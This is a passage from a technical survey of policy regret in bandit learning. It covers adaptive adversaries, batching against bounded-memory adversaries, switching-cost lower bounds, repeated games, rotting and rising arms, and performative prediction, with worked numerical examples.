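$$\max_i\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T x_t(I_1,\dots,I_{t-1},i)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T x_t(I_1,\dots,I_t),$$

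and policy regret is

$$\max_i\;\sum_{t=1}^T x_t(i,\dots,i,i)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T x_t(I_1,\dots,I_t).$$

The second term in both definitions is the learner's own expected reward, so only the benchmark differs. Static regret replaces the last pull with $i$ and keeps the learner's earlier pulls. Its benchmark is therefore the reward for pulling arm $i$ while the adversary reacts to the original pulls, which is impossible. Policy regret replaces the earlier pulls as well, so its benchmark is a total that the learner could have earned.

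If the adversary is oblivious, $x_t$ depends only on the arm pulled in round $t$, so policy regret equals static regret. Policy regret therefore doesn't correct every fault of static regret. For example, the seller who gave items away for half the run and then charged for them followed a fixed timetable, so the buyer's policy regret was as close to zero as its static regret.

### An adversary that never forgives

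No algorithm can guarantee small policy regret against every adaptive adversary. The proof by Arora, Dekel and Tewari uses only the learner's first pull.

1. Let $y$ be the arm that the learner is most likely to pull in round 1, and $p$ the probability that it does so. With K arms, $p$ is at least $1/K$.
2. Every arm gives 1 in round 1.
3. If the first pull was $y$, every arm gives 0 in all later rounds. If it was any other arm, every arm gives 1 in all later rounds.
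4. With probability $p$ the learner loses $T-1$. A learner that had pulled some other arm throughout would have earned $T$, so the policy regret is at least $p(T-1)$.
5. Within any round all arms give the same reward, so the static regret is zero.

Over 20,000 rounds, a learner that starts with a fair coin toss between two arms has a policy regret of about 10,000, and a deterministic learner has a policy regret of nearly 20,000. Only the choice in round 1 matters, and the learner has no information when it makes that choice. The same happens without a hostile environment if a choice permanently closes off better options and the learner cannot recognise it beforehand.

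Exp3 also fails against an adversary that reacts more gradually. This adversary repeats Exp3's calculations to find the current probabilities, then sets each arm's loss (1 minus its reward) equal to that arm's probability. With two arms, Exp3's expected loss per round is $p_1^2+p_2^2$, which is at least ½, so its expected total loss over 20,000 rounds is at least 10,000.

If the learner had pulled arm 1 in every round, the adversary's copy would have divided the loss $p_1$ by the probability $p_1$ and recorded an estimated loss of 1 each time. Arm 1's weight in the copy would have shrunk steadily, and both its probability and the actual loss would have gone to zero. With the usual step size for this run length, about 0.0059, the losses would have added up to about 118. Exp3's policy regret is therefore at least about 9,880, although its static regret is at most 235.

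### Holding each choice for a batch

Both adversaries react to pulls from arbitrarily long ago. Arora, Dekel and Tewari therefore considered adversaries with a memory of $m$ rounds, meaning that the reward in round $t$ depends on the current pull and the $m$ pulls before it, and on nothing earlier. An oblivious adversary has $m=0$. The reaction may be different in every round, as long as it looks back only $m$ rounds. (Rested arms, which change with the number of times the learner has pulled them, have unlimited memory in this sense and need other assumptions.)

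Rewards that depend on even one previous round can mislead an ordinary algorithm. Say arm 2 always gives 0.5, and arm 1 gives 0.9 if the learner also pulled it in the previous round and 0.1 if not. To a learner that mostly pulls arm 2, arm 1 looks bad because it gives 0.1 nearly every time the learner tries it. The learner's static regret is about zero, but its policy regret is about 8,000.

The remedy is to pull each arm enough times in a row to see what reward it gives when the learner stays with it. The learner can do this with any bandit algorithm by dividing the run into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than $m$. At the start of each batch the algorithm chooses an arm, the learner pulls it τ times, and the algorithm receives the average reward as if the batch were a single round. With batches of 31 rounds, arm 1 in the example averages 0.87 even when the learner has just switched from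 arm 2.

Suppose the original algorithm's static regret over $n$ rounds is at most $R(n)$ against adaptive adversaries. The policy regret of the batched version has three parts.

1. The algorithm makes about $T/\tau$ choices, so its static regret is at most $R(T/\tau)$ in units of average reward. Each unit stands for τ rounds, which makes $\tau R(T/\tau)$.
2. This compares the learner with arm $i$ as it would have paid in each batch after the learner's earlier pulls. In the first $m$ rounds of a batch, those pulls can still affect the reward, by at most 1 per round. From then on the last $m$ pulls are all of arm $i$, and the reward is exactly what it would have been had the learner pulled $i$ from the start. The difference is at most $m$ per batch, or $Tm/\tau$ in all.
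3. If τ does not divide $T$, up to τ rounds are left over.

The total is at most

$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac T\tau\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

For an algorithm with $R(n)=C\sqrt n$, the first term is $C\sqrt{T\tau}$, which grows with the batch length $\tau$, while the second term shrinks. With $\tau$ of order $T^{1/3}$, both are of order $T^{2/3}$. More generally, batching turns static regret of order $T^q$ into policy regret of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$.

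With two arms, 20,000 rounds and $m=1$, a batch length of about 31 rounds minimizes the bound on Exp3's policy regret, at about 2,000. This is more than eight times the bound on static regret, but only about a quarter of the 8,000 lost in the example.

The learner can choose τ without knowing $m$, but the bound is then proportional to $m+1$. For $m=10$, batches of 31 rounds give a bound of about 7,800, and batches of 142 rounds give about 4,400. A learner that knows $m$ can also drop the first $m$ rewards of each batch from the average. The algorithm run on the batches then needs a guarantee only against oblivious adversaries.

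The method also works for stronger comparisons. A learner that runs Exp3.S inside the batches can compete with sequences that switch arms S times. Each switch adds at most τ to the loss, so policy regret is still of order $T^{2/3}$ for a fixed S. The method also works for swap regret.

### Switching costs

The simplest adversary with a one-round memory fixes all rewards in advance and subtracts 1 from the learner's reward whenever it changes arms. Such penalties are common in practice, for example in factories that have to reconfigure a production line and on websites whose visitors dislike constant changes (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013, *Bandits with Switching Costs*). Playing one arm throughout incurs no penalty, so policy regret is static regret on the fixed rewards plus the number of switches.

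When two arms always give a reward of ½, Exp3's probabilities stay near one half for most of the run, and a rough calculation gives about 9,000 switches in 20,000 rounds. Keeping the same arm throughout each batch of 31 rounds limits the number to 645. Dekel and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose regret without switching costs is of order $\sqrt T$ can face rewards that make it switch in a constant share of the rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

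If the learner sees every arm's reward in each round, it can learn about the other arms without pulling them, so switching costs hardly matter. Known algorithms keep regret plus the number of switches to order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$. Under bandit feedback the learner has to switch arms to learn about them, and batching keeps the same total to order $T^{2/3}$. In 2012 nobody knew whether a better rate was possible.

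### Why the two-thirds power is unavoidable

Dekel and colleagues settled the question with a reward table in which the learner gains information only by switching arms. One hidden arm gives ε more than each of the others in every round. All arms also share a level $W_t$ that moves at random, and the difficulty of the problem depends on how it moves. The learner sees only one reward per round, so it can't tell whether a high reward comes from the arm or from the level.

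If the level were independent noise in each round, the learner could pull arm 1 for a long stretch, switch just once to arm 2 for another, and compare the averages.

If the level were an ordinary random walk, in which each round adds a small random step to the last, the player could learn about the gap ε only from the steps at which it switched arms. But over $T$ rounds the walk moves a distance proportional to $\sqrt T$ and leaves the required range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues note that an earlier $T^{2/3}$ lower bound, from *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013), allowed rewards to drift that far.

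The solution is a random walk whose steps span different numbers of rounds. The level in round $t$ is the level of an earlier "parent" round plus fresh noise. The parent's number is $t$ with the last 1 in its binary form changed to 0. For example, round 180 is 10110100 in binary, so its parent is 10110000, which is round 176. The parent of 176 is 160, the parent of 160 is 128, and the parent of 128 is 0. This walk has two properties, described next for $T = 20,000$.

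- Every level is a sum of at most 15 noise terms, so the walk stays within bounds.
- At most 15 rounds have their parent on the other side of any given moment, so a switch at that moment creates at most 15 useful comparisons.

The lower bound follows from counting these comparisons. Each comparison between a round and its parent on a different arm shows a difference of ε through noise with standard deviation σ, so it contributes at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Dekel and colleagues take σ of order $1/\log T$ and ε of order $(K/T)^{1/3}/\log T$. A learner then needs on the order of $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\log T$ switches to find the hidden arm, and each switch adds to its loss. If it switches much less often, it usually fails to find the arm and loses about ε in most rounds, which adds up to the same order.

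The proved bound is

$$\frac{K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{100\log_2 T},$$

which is less than 1 for two arms and 20,000 rounds, so it is a statement about growth and not about runs of this size. Still, it was the first known case in which bandit feedback changes the power of $T$ in the minimax regret and not only the dependence on K. If each switch costs $c$ instead of 1, the order is multiplied by $c^{1/3}$.

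A switching cost is a special case of a one-round memory, so $2/3$ is also the best possible power of $T$ in the regret against bounded-memory adversaries in general. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that, in their setting with drifting rewards, a bounded-memory adversary can force regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms, even on a learner with full information. This learner sees what every arm pays after the pulls the learner has made, but not what the arms would have paid after different pulls.

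### Getting more out of each switch

Batching and the lower bound differed by a logarithmic factor until Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found the exact order of the minimax regret for oblivious rewards and a switching cost of 1. Apart from a cap at $T$, it is

$$K^{1/3}\left(\frac{T}{\ln(2+T/K)}\right)^{2/3}.$$

Simple batching, whose regret is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, is therefore not optimal. The result also disproves a published claim that Tsallis-Switch, a batched relative of Tsallis-INF, is optimal up to a constant. The logarithm in Dekel and colleagues' lower bound was missing from the argument for that claim.

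The improvement comes from the same structure as the lower bound. In the multi-scale walk, a switch creates comparisons at distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on, and a learner that only averages whole batches wastes most of them. Gan's learner picks two candidate arms for each block and changes from one to the other at a random moment. It then compares the average rewards just before and just after a switch over windows of 1, 2, 4 and so on rounds, and weights each window length equally. A block of 1,024 rounds has five window lengths, the longest being 16 rounds. Rewards next to a switch fall into every window, so they count the most, and they are also the least affected by any slow movement that the arms share.

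When the learner holds an arm for a whole block, an arm that does badly in one round may well do badly in the others. Gan handles this correlation with "detours". After a randomly chosen round, the learner may move to a freshly drawn arm for a short time, and it is more likely to do so when the reward in that round was low. On average, the detours exactly offset the term that the correlation adds to the regret bound. They don't affect the rewards around the switch, so the comparison remains unbiased. The learner makes at most four switches inside a block. Because each switch is now more useful, the learner can use blocks that are longer by a factor of about $\ln^{2/3}(T/K)$ and switch less often overall.

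For two arms and 20,000 rounds, with constants set to 1, Gan's bound is about 210 and the batching bound about 930. But the proved constant in Gan's bound is 310, so the bound is below $T$ only from about 400,000 rounds. The constant for batched Exp3 with two arms is about 2.7, so Gan's bound is the smaller one only when $T$ has more than 700 digits. In practice batching remains the method to use, and Gan's result matters for the theoretical question of how regret grows with $T$.

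### Limiting the size of the reaction

Another restriction lets rewards depend on the entire history, but only weakly. In *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) assume that changing the history before round $t$ changes an arm's mean reward in that round by at most $\varepsilon_t$, and that over any stretch of rounds the $\varepsilon_t$ add up to at most a constant $C$ times the square root of the stretch's length. Neither this condition nor a memory bound implies the other. A switching cost has a memory of one round but changes the reward by a full unit, so it violates this condition.

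Their algorithm is for learners who see all rewards, and their theorem bounds pseudo-regret, not policy regret, by order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms. Under their assumption, though, policy regret is at most pseudo-regret plus $C\sqrt T$. This is because policy regret compares the learner with the reward arm $i$ would have given after a different history, and a different history changes the arm's mean in round $t$ by at most $\varepsilon_t$. This argument doesn't depend on what the learner sees, so the bound also holds for bandit algorithms. With $C = 1$, Exp3's policy regret over 20,000 rounds on two arms is at most about 235 + 141 = 376, without batching.

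This assumption is strong, however. A total of 141 over 20,000 rounds lets the learner's past choices shift an arm's reward by an average of only 0.007 per round. But an advertisement whose click rate falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as people tire of it can spend thousands of rounds 0.8 below the rate it would have had without being shown.

### Repeated games

Policy regret matters most in games where players gain from cooperating, because minimizing static regret there can lead to the wrong behaviour. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. In any single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so a learner with small static regret ends up defecting in nearly every round.

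Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the learner's previous move. Over 20,000 rounds, a learner that always defects earns about 4,000, while one that always cooperates earns 12,000. The defector has zero static regret but a policy regret of about 8,000. Tit-for-tat depends only on the learner's previous move, so the batching theorem applies, and batched Exp3 earns at least about 10,000 on average.

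Opponents who learn are harder to classify. Arora and colleagues showed in 2018 that if both players use Exp3, their policy regret is also of order $\sqrt T$. Exp3 is stable, in that changing the opponent's last few moves shifts its probabilities by only order $1/\sqrt T$. The opponent's reaction to a change of arm is therefore too small to matter, and the conflict in their two-armed example cannot arise. But the benchmark in this theorem replaces only the learner's last $m$ pulls, for a fixed $m$, while an Exp3 opponent takes thousands of rounds to respond fully. The theorem doesn't cover what the learner would have earned by committing to one arm from the start and waiting for the opponent to adjust.

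When both players have small policy regret in this sense, their play approaches what the paper calls a policy equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by changing to a fixed move if the others carry on as before. Every coarse correlated equilibrium is a policy equilibrium, but some policy equilibria are not coarse correlated equilibria, so small policy regret allows outcomes that small static regret rules out.

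Liu and colleagues compare the learner with strategies that react to the history of play, as tit-for-tat does. By their measure, two tit-for-tat players have small regret. They prove that no learner can keep this regret small unless the comparison strategy changes slowly over time and both that strategy and the opponents have imperfect memory.

A rule that looks back only a fixed number of rounds doesn't count as imperfect memory here, because players can store information in their own moves. For example, an opponent might cooperate only if both players cooperated in the previous round. If the learner defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, and its own defection then makes it defect in every later round. It behaves exactly like the adversary that never forgives, even though it looks back only one round.

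Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of older rounds to fade exponentially, at a rate γ per round. Their simplest efficient algorithm needs γ to be at most 1/8 with two players. The last round can then lower an opponent's probability of any move by at most an eighth of its value, so even a noisy version of tit-for-tat reacts too strongly. The algorithms also need the opponents' full strategies after each round, which a bandit learner doesn't see.

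Policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible even when the opponent's reactions are not this weak, if it always reacts by the same rule. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, studies games played in episodes of several moves, where the learner gets only partial information about a hidden state. In each episode, the opponent chooses its strategy by applying a fixed rule to the learner's last $m$ strategies. If the rule varies smoothly with those strategies and the learner's observations are informative enough, the learner can achieve policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. This rate is optimal because a matching lower bound holds even when the opponent doesn't react.

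The method resembles batching, but with batches that can grow. The learner keeps one strategy for an epoch, and each epoch may last up to twice as long as the one before, but it ends early if the data contradict the model behind the learner's choice. For episodes of fixed length, the rounds in which the opponent is still adjusting to a new strategy add only a term of order $m\ln T$ to the regret. The $T^{2/3}$ lower bound for switching costs doesn't apply because its proof uses rewards that move along an unpredictable path, so that the learner can compare two arms only around a switch. Here the opponent follows a fixed rule, so what the learner finds out in one epoch remains true in later ones.

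## Modelling how rewards depend on past choices

Batching protects a learner when the effect of past pulls on rewards ends within a fixed number of rounds. It does not help when the effect lasts, as when people tire of an advertisement for good, and its regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ even when the effect is simple. The alternative is to assume a model of how pulls change the rewards and have the learner estimate the model's unknown details.

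Research of this kind usually compares the learner with the best sequence of pulls, with the arms responding to that sequence. This standard is harder to meet than the single fixed arm used in ordinary policy regret. In *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, Malik, Li and Singh (2022) call regret against this standard complete policy regret and look for restrictions on the environment that make it manageable. They limit the environment's memory to $m$ rounds. Models of rotting and rising arms put no limit on memory and instead restrict the direction in which rewards change.

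### Rotting arms

A rotting arm's mean reward $\mu_i(n)$ never increases with $n$, the number of times the learner has already pulled arm $i$. Suppose arm 1 is an advertisement whose mean reward starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.00004 with each pull, and arm 2 always has mean reward 0.5. Over 20,000 rounds, pulling only one of the arms gives an expected total reward of about 10,000. An optimal plan is to pull arm 1 for 10,000 rounds, until its mean reward reaches 0.5, and then pull arm 2 for the rest. This gives an expected total of about 7,000 + 5,000 = 12,000.

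This plan is greedy, since it always pulls the arm with the highest current reward. Heidari, Kearns and Roth (2016) proved in *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* that greedy play is optimal for any set of known rotting arms. If each arm's rewards are written in a column, with the first at the top, a policy takes T numbers, each time the top remaining number in some column. Because the numbers never increase down a column, always taking the largest available number gives the T largest numbers in the whole table.

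If the learner doesn't know in advance how each arm's rewards fall with repeated pulls, but the rewards have no noise, it can pull the arm whose last reward was highest. It then wastes at most one pull per arm, because it sees each drop as soon as it happens, so its regret is at most K. Heidari and colleagues also showed that regret of order K is unavoidable. If all arms but one give a reward of 1 once and then nothing, the learner has to pull about half of them a second time before it finds the one that keeps giving rewards.

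### Why windows of recent rounds do badly

When rewards are noisy, the learner has to average them, and if an arm's rewards fall as it is pulled, the old rewards make the average too high. Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017), in *Rotting Bandits*, tested whether algorithms for restless arms could handle this. One arm had a mean of 0.5, and the other had a mean of 1 for its first 7,500 pulls and 0.4 after that. They ran UCB1, discounted UCB and sliding-window UCB for 30,000 rounds, after tuning the discount and the window. Their own algorithm had lower regret than each of the three in all 100 runs.

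Algorithms that discount old rewards or use only a window of recent rounds keep returning to abandoned arms, which wastes pulls here because a rotting arm can't recover. Levine and colleagues' algorithm instead averages each arm's last $M$ pulls, however long ago they were. After pulling every arm $M$ times, it always pulls the arm with the highest average. With $M$ of order $(T/K)^{2/3}$, its regret is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

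Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, conclude from these tests and their own that forgetting and random exploration lead to linear regret on rotting arms. This conclusion is too strong for rewards between 0 and 1. The means of K rotting arms then move by at most K in total, whatever the learner does, so the earlier bounds for slow reactions cover sliding-window UCB and restarted Exp3.P. Those bounds compare the learner with the best arm available in each round, given its own past pulls. For rotting arms, this benchmark's total reward is at least as high as that of the best sequence. After $t-1$ pulls, at least one of the $t$ largest numbers in the table remains, so the best reward available in round $t$ is at least the $t$-th largest number. The regret is therefore at most of order $T^{2/3}$ if the window grows suitably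 with T. Linear regret can arise if the window doesn't grow, or if one pull of a worn-out arm can lose an unlimited amount, which is possible in Seznec and colleagues' model because its rewards have no lower limit.

### RAW-UCB

A learner that uses the assumption fully can do better than $T^{2/3}$. Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2018), in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*, reached regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithms, the same as for fixed means. Their algorithm compares the arms over their last pull, then their last two pulls, and so on, and drops an arm as soon as its average is too low for noise to explain. The 2020 algorithm, RAW-UCB (for "rotting adaptive window"), uses the same averages in a simpler way. Let $\bar x_i^h$ be the average of arm $i$'s last $h$ rewards and $n_i$ its number of pulls so far. For rewards between 0 and 1, and with the tuning that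 the theory requires, the index is

$$\min_{1\le h\le n_i}\left(\bar x_i^h+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{h}}\right),$$

and the learner pulls the arm with the highest index. The bonus is UCB1's, applied to every window that ends with the arm's latest pull.

Since an arm's mean reward never rises, its average over any past window is at least its current value. The observed average over each window, plus a confidence bonus, is therefore an upper bound on the arm's next mean reward with high probability. RAW-UCB uses the smallest of these bounds. Short windows can give loose bounds because their bonuses are large, and long ones because they include outdated rewards.

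In the running example, arm 1's mean drops from 0.9 to 0.1 after 10,000 rounds, while arm 2's stays at 0.5. If we replace every random average with its expected value, RAW-UCB behaves like UCB1 before the drop and pulls arm 1 a total of 9,906 times. The table shows arm 1 after 50 more pulls, around round 10,390.

| Window (last pulls of arm 1) | Average | Bonus | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 1.360 | 1.460 |
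| 50 | 0.100 | 0.608 | 0.708 |
| 200 | 0.700 | 0.304 | 1.004 |
| 9,956 | 0.896 | 0.043 | 0.939 |

The smallest bound comes from the window that starts at the change, even though the learner never tests for a change. UCB1 would use the last row, where the bound for arm 1 is still 0.939. Between the change and the end of the run, RAW-UCB pulls arm 1 about 100 times, while UCB1 pulls it 7,537 times. RAW-UCB's total dynamic regret is about 80, compared with 3,050 for UCB1.

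The proof of the regret bound rests on one inequality, which holds unless the noise is exceptionally large:

1. The mean of the best arm on offer is at most that arm's index.
2. The arm that the learner pulls has an index at least as high.
3. For any $h$, the pulled arm's index is at most the average of its last $h$ means plus twice the bonus for $h$ pulls.

So for every $h$, the average reward from the last $h$ pulls of that arm was at most two bonuses below the best reward currently available. Over $h$ pulls, the loss is of order $\sqrt{h\ln T}$, and summing over K arms that share T pulls gives order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$.

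The guarantee for rested arms has this order. With K = 2 and T = 20,000, it is about 1,800. For restless arms whose means only fall, Seznec and colleagues proved regret of order $\sqrt{(L+1)KT\ln T}$ for L changes and $(KV\ln T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for a variation budget V. The learner doesn't have to know L, V, T or whether the arms are rested or restless. For the running example, the bound is about 2,570, almost the same as the bound for Exp3.S, which requires both T and S as inputs.

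Assuming that mean rewards only fall doesn't lower the order of worst-case regret for restless arms, as Seznec and colleagues showed with matching lower bounds, but it does allow lower regret on easier problems. Theorem 31.2 in Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook shows that any policy with logarithmic regret on fixed means has nearly linear regret on some changing problem. The proof relies on an improvement in an arm the policy rarely plays, which can't happen when means only fall. With falling means, RAW-UCB has regret of about $8\ln T/\Delta$ per worse arm in each stretch between changes, the same leading term as UCB1 on fixed means.

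Seznec and colleagues also tested RAW-UCB on click records from Yahoo's front page, using evening and night hours, when readers' interest in the articles tended to fall. They did not force the estimated click rates to decrease at every step, so the data slightly violated the assumption that rewards never increase. With a smaller bonus tuned on a different benchmark, RAW-UCB had lower regret than Exp3.S, most clearly on a day when one article was far ahead of the others.

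### One arm that wears out and one that expires

RAW-UCB works whether every arm is rested, meaning its reward falls with use, or every arm is restless, meaning its reward falls with time. Seznec and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when the two kinds are mixed. Even with one arm of each kind, no noise, and at most one drop per arm, any learner can lose about $T/8$ over $T$ rounds relative to the best sequence of choices.

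Let arm 2 be restless, with a reward of ½ in the first half of the run and 0 afterwards. Arm 1 is rested and gives a reward of 1, either on every pull or only on its first $T/2$ pulls, after which it gives 0. The learner can't tell which until at least halfway through the run, when arm 2 no longer gives any reward. Let $n$ be the number of times the learner pulls arm 2 in the first half.

- If arm 1 lasts, each of those pulls loses ½, so the learner loses at least $n/2$.
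- If arm 1 wears out, the best plan is to collect ½ from arm 2 for the first half and save arm 1 for the second, which earns $3T/4$. The learner gets at most $T/2$ from arm 1 and $n/2$ from arm 2, so it loses at least $(T/2-n)/2$.

For T = 20,000 the smallest possible losses are as follows.

| Pulls of arm 2 in the first half | Loss if arm 1 lasts | Loss if arm 1 wears out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
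| 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

Arm 2's reward is available only now, while arm 1's will still be there later. Whether the learner should take arm 2's ½ first depends on how long arm 1's reward will last. Even if the learner knows which arm is rested, it can find that out only by pulling arm 1 until its reward runs out.

Greedy play is no longer optimal, even for a player who knows both arms. If arm 1 wears out, the greedy player pulls the arm with the highest current reward in every round. The player's dynamic regret along its own path is therefore zero, but it earns 5,000 less than the best plan.

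### Rising arms

An arm can also improve with use, as a worker does with practice. Each pull then has value beyond its immediate reward, because it raises the rewards of later pulls. Heidari and colleagues showed that if all arms improve this way and the learner knows their reward functions, the best plan is to pull a single arm throughout. If a plan uses two arms, moving all the pulls to the arm with the higher final reward never lowers the total, because each moved pull earns at least as much as before.

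Learning which arm to pull is much harder with rising arms than with rotting arms. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of $n/10{,}000$ on its $n$-th pull until the reward reaches 1 and stays there, while arm 2 always gives 0.5. Over 20,000 rounds, always pulling arm 1 earns 15,000 and always pulling arm 2 earns 10,000. UCB1 pulls arm 1 about 70 times, at which point its reward is 0.007, and settles on arm 2. UCB1 estimates arm 1's current reward accurately, but its bonus covers only error in that estimate, not the increase that thousands more pulls would bring. It therefore earns about 5,000 less than always pulling arm 1. Its static regret is still tiny because, given the pulls UCB1 actually made, arm 1 would have given almost no reward in any round.

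Heidari and colleagues handle this by using an optimistic estimate of each arm's total future reward. They assume that rewards have no noise and that each arm's gains shrink with practice, so its reward can't rise faster than it did at the last pull. The learner pulls the arms in turn and computes two totals for each. The lower total assumes that the reward stays at its present level, and the higher total assumes that it keeps rising at its latest rate until it reaches 1. The learner drops an arm when its higher total is no more than another arm's lower total. In the example, the learner drops arm 2 after pulling each arm about 5,860 times, and it loses about 2,930.

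In general the regret is at most K times the number of pulls it takes to tell the arms apart, and no algorithm can do much better. Several arms may rise together for a long time before all but one level off, and the learner has to pull each arm that far to find out which one keeps rising. Blum and Ravichandran, in *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, measured the same difficulty by the ratio of the algorithm's total reward to the best total. For any randomised algorithm, there are K rising arms with shrinking gains on which it earns at most a constant times $1/\sqrt K$ of the best total. They also give an algorithm that nearly achieves this ratio.

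The simplest case with noise is linear growth, in which arm $i$ has mean $b_i+c_in$ on its $n$-th pull. Amichay and Mansour (2025), in *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift*, proved that the minimax regret is of order $K^{3/5}T^{4/5}$, up to logarithms. Their algorithm pulls each arm $2M$ times, averages the first $M$ rewards and the last $M$, draws a line through the two averages and commits to the arm with the highest predicted total. The order follows from two losses:

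- Exploration takes $2KM$ rounds, so it loses an amount of order $KM$.
- Each average has an error of order $1/\sqrt M$, and the averages are $M$ pulls apart, so the slope has an error of order $M^{-3/2}$. That error grows with every predicted round, and the predicted total is off by an amount of order $T^2M^{-3/2}$.

The two are equal when $M$ is of order $T^{4/5}K^{-2/5}$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then for K = 2 and T = 20,000, $M$ is about 2,100, exploration takes about 8,400 rounds and the regret is about 4,200. The comparable regret for arms with fixed means, $\sqrt{KT}$, is 200.

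When rewards depend on past pulls, even the choice between identical arms matters. If two arms each pay $n/20{,}000$ on their $n$-th pull, staying with one for 20,000 pulls earns about 10,000, while alternating earns about 5,000. Amichay and Mansour point out that an earlier UCB-based method for rising arms has linear regret on the problems they use to prove their lower bound.

### Hidden states that past actions move

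In the models so far, pulling one arm changes only that arm. But showing someone crime films may also change how much they enjoy thrillers. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, study a model in which every action moves a hidden state that affects all later rewards. An action is a vector $u_t$ of length at most 1, and the state $x_t$ might represent a user's current tastes:

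$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+\text{noise},\qquad r_t=u_t^{\top}Cx_t+\text{noise}.$$

The learner sees only the reward $r_t$ and does not know the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. Each reward depends on how the current action combines with every earlier one, so the best plan may use different actions over time. The benchmark is therefore the best sequence of actions that a planner who knew the matrices could fix in advance.

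The model's main restriction is stability, which means that an action's influence shrinks by at least a constant factor per round in the long run. If the influence is multiplied by 0.9 each round, about 0.5% of it remains after 50 rounds. Hwang and colleagues use this property as follows.

1. Ignore the influence of actions more than $m$ rounds old. The error shrinks exponentially in $m$.
2. Divide the run into blocks and use the first $m$ rounds of each as a warm-up. The later rewards then depend only on actions within the same block, apart from the ignored influence.
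3. Treat a whole block of actions as one big action. Its approximate reward is a linear function of unknown numbers that never change, so the learner can keep confidence bounds on them and choose the block with the highest optimistic estimate.

Repeating the best block of $H$ rounds for the whole run loses reward of order $Tm/H$ relative to the best sequence. Choosing $H$ of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, keeps this loss small enough for the regret to be of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. An earlier method that explores first and then commits to a plan had regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

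The warm-up works like dropping the first $m$ rewards of a batch against an adversary with bounded memory. The improvement to $\sqrt T$ is possible because the matrices stay fixed, so every block adds to the same estimate. The stability assumption rules out permanent effects, including arms that wear out and never recover. Finding the best block can also be slow, because with a finite set of actions the number of possible blocks grows exponentially with their length.

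### Separating the learner's influence from outside change

A prediction can change what it predicts. If a navigation system sends everyone leaving a concert down the same quick side road, the road becomes congested. The study of such effects, called performative prediction, began in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes its central object, a map $D(\theta)$ from each model $\theta$ to the data that appear once somebody deploys it. The paper compares the problem to a bandit with a continuous range of arms, except that the learner sees the resulting data as well as a reward.

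When a model affects the data it is judged on, it can be stable or optimal. A stable model has the smallest loss of any model on the data that it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the smallest loss when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. Stability resembles having no static regret, and optimality resembles having no policy regret. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, always defecting is stable, but always cooperating is better.

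In the basic setup, the environment has no memory and the map never changes. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add change from outside. In round $t$, the data come from

$$(1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta)+\alpha_tP_t,$$

where $P_t$ is a distribution that the learner doesn't influence and $\alpha_t$ is its share. They analyse repeated retraining, in which each new model is the best fit to the latest data. Its regret compares it with the stable model of each round, and it is at most a constant times

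$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\text{initial distance}+\text{total movement of the stable model}\Bigr).$$

Here γ is the strength of the data's dependence on the model multiplied by the largest value of $1-\alpha_t$, and it has to be below 1. If γ would be 1.2 without outside data, the theorem gives no guarantee. If half of the data come from outside, γ falls to 0.6 and the guarantee holds with a factor of 2.5. Outside data therefore make retraining more stable, but when these data change quickly, the stable model moves and the regret grows. Retraining doesn't require knowing what share of the data comes from outside.

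Reaching the optimal model is harder. Lee and Zrnic's method deploys slightly altered models to measure how the data respond. Its regret is of order $d\sqrt T(1+V)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $V$ is the total movement of the optimal model. The theorem requires each round's loss, including the effect of the data's response, to be convex in $\theta$, and the bound becomes useless if $V$ grows as fast as $\sqrt T$.

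Rested and restless arms can't be combined in this way, but here a mixture of the learner's influence and outside change is harmless. The difference is that the data in each round depend only on the current model and outside change, not on earlier models, so the learner can't use anything up or save it for later.

### What a correct model gains and a wrong one costs

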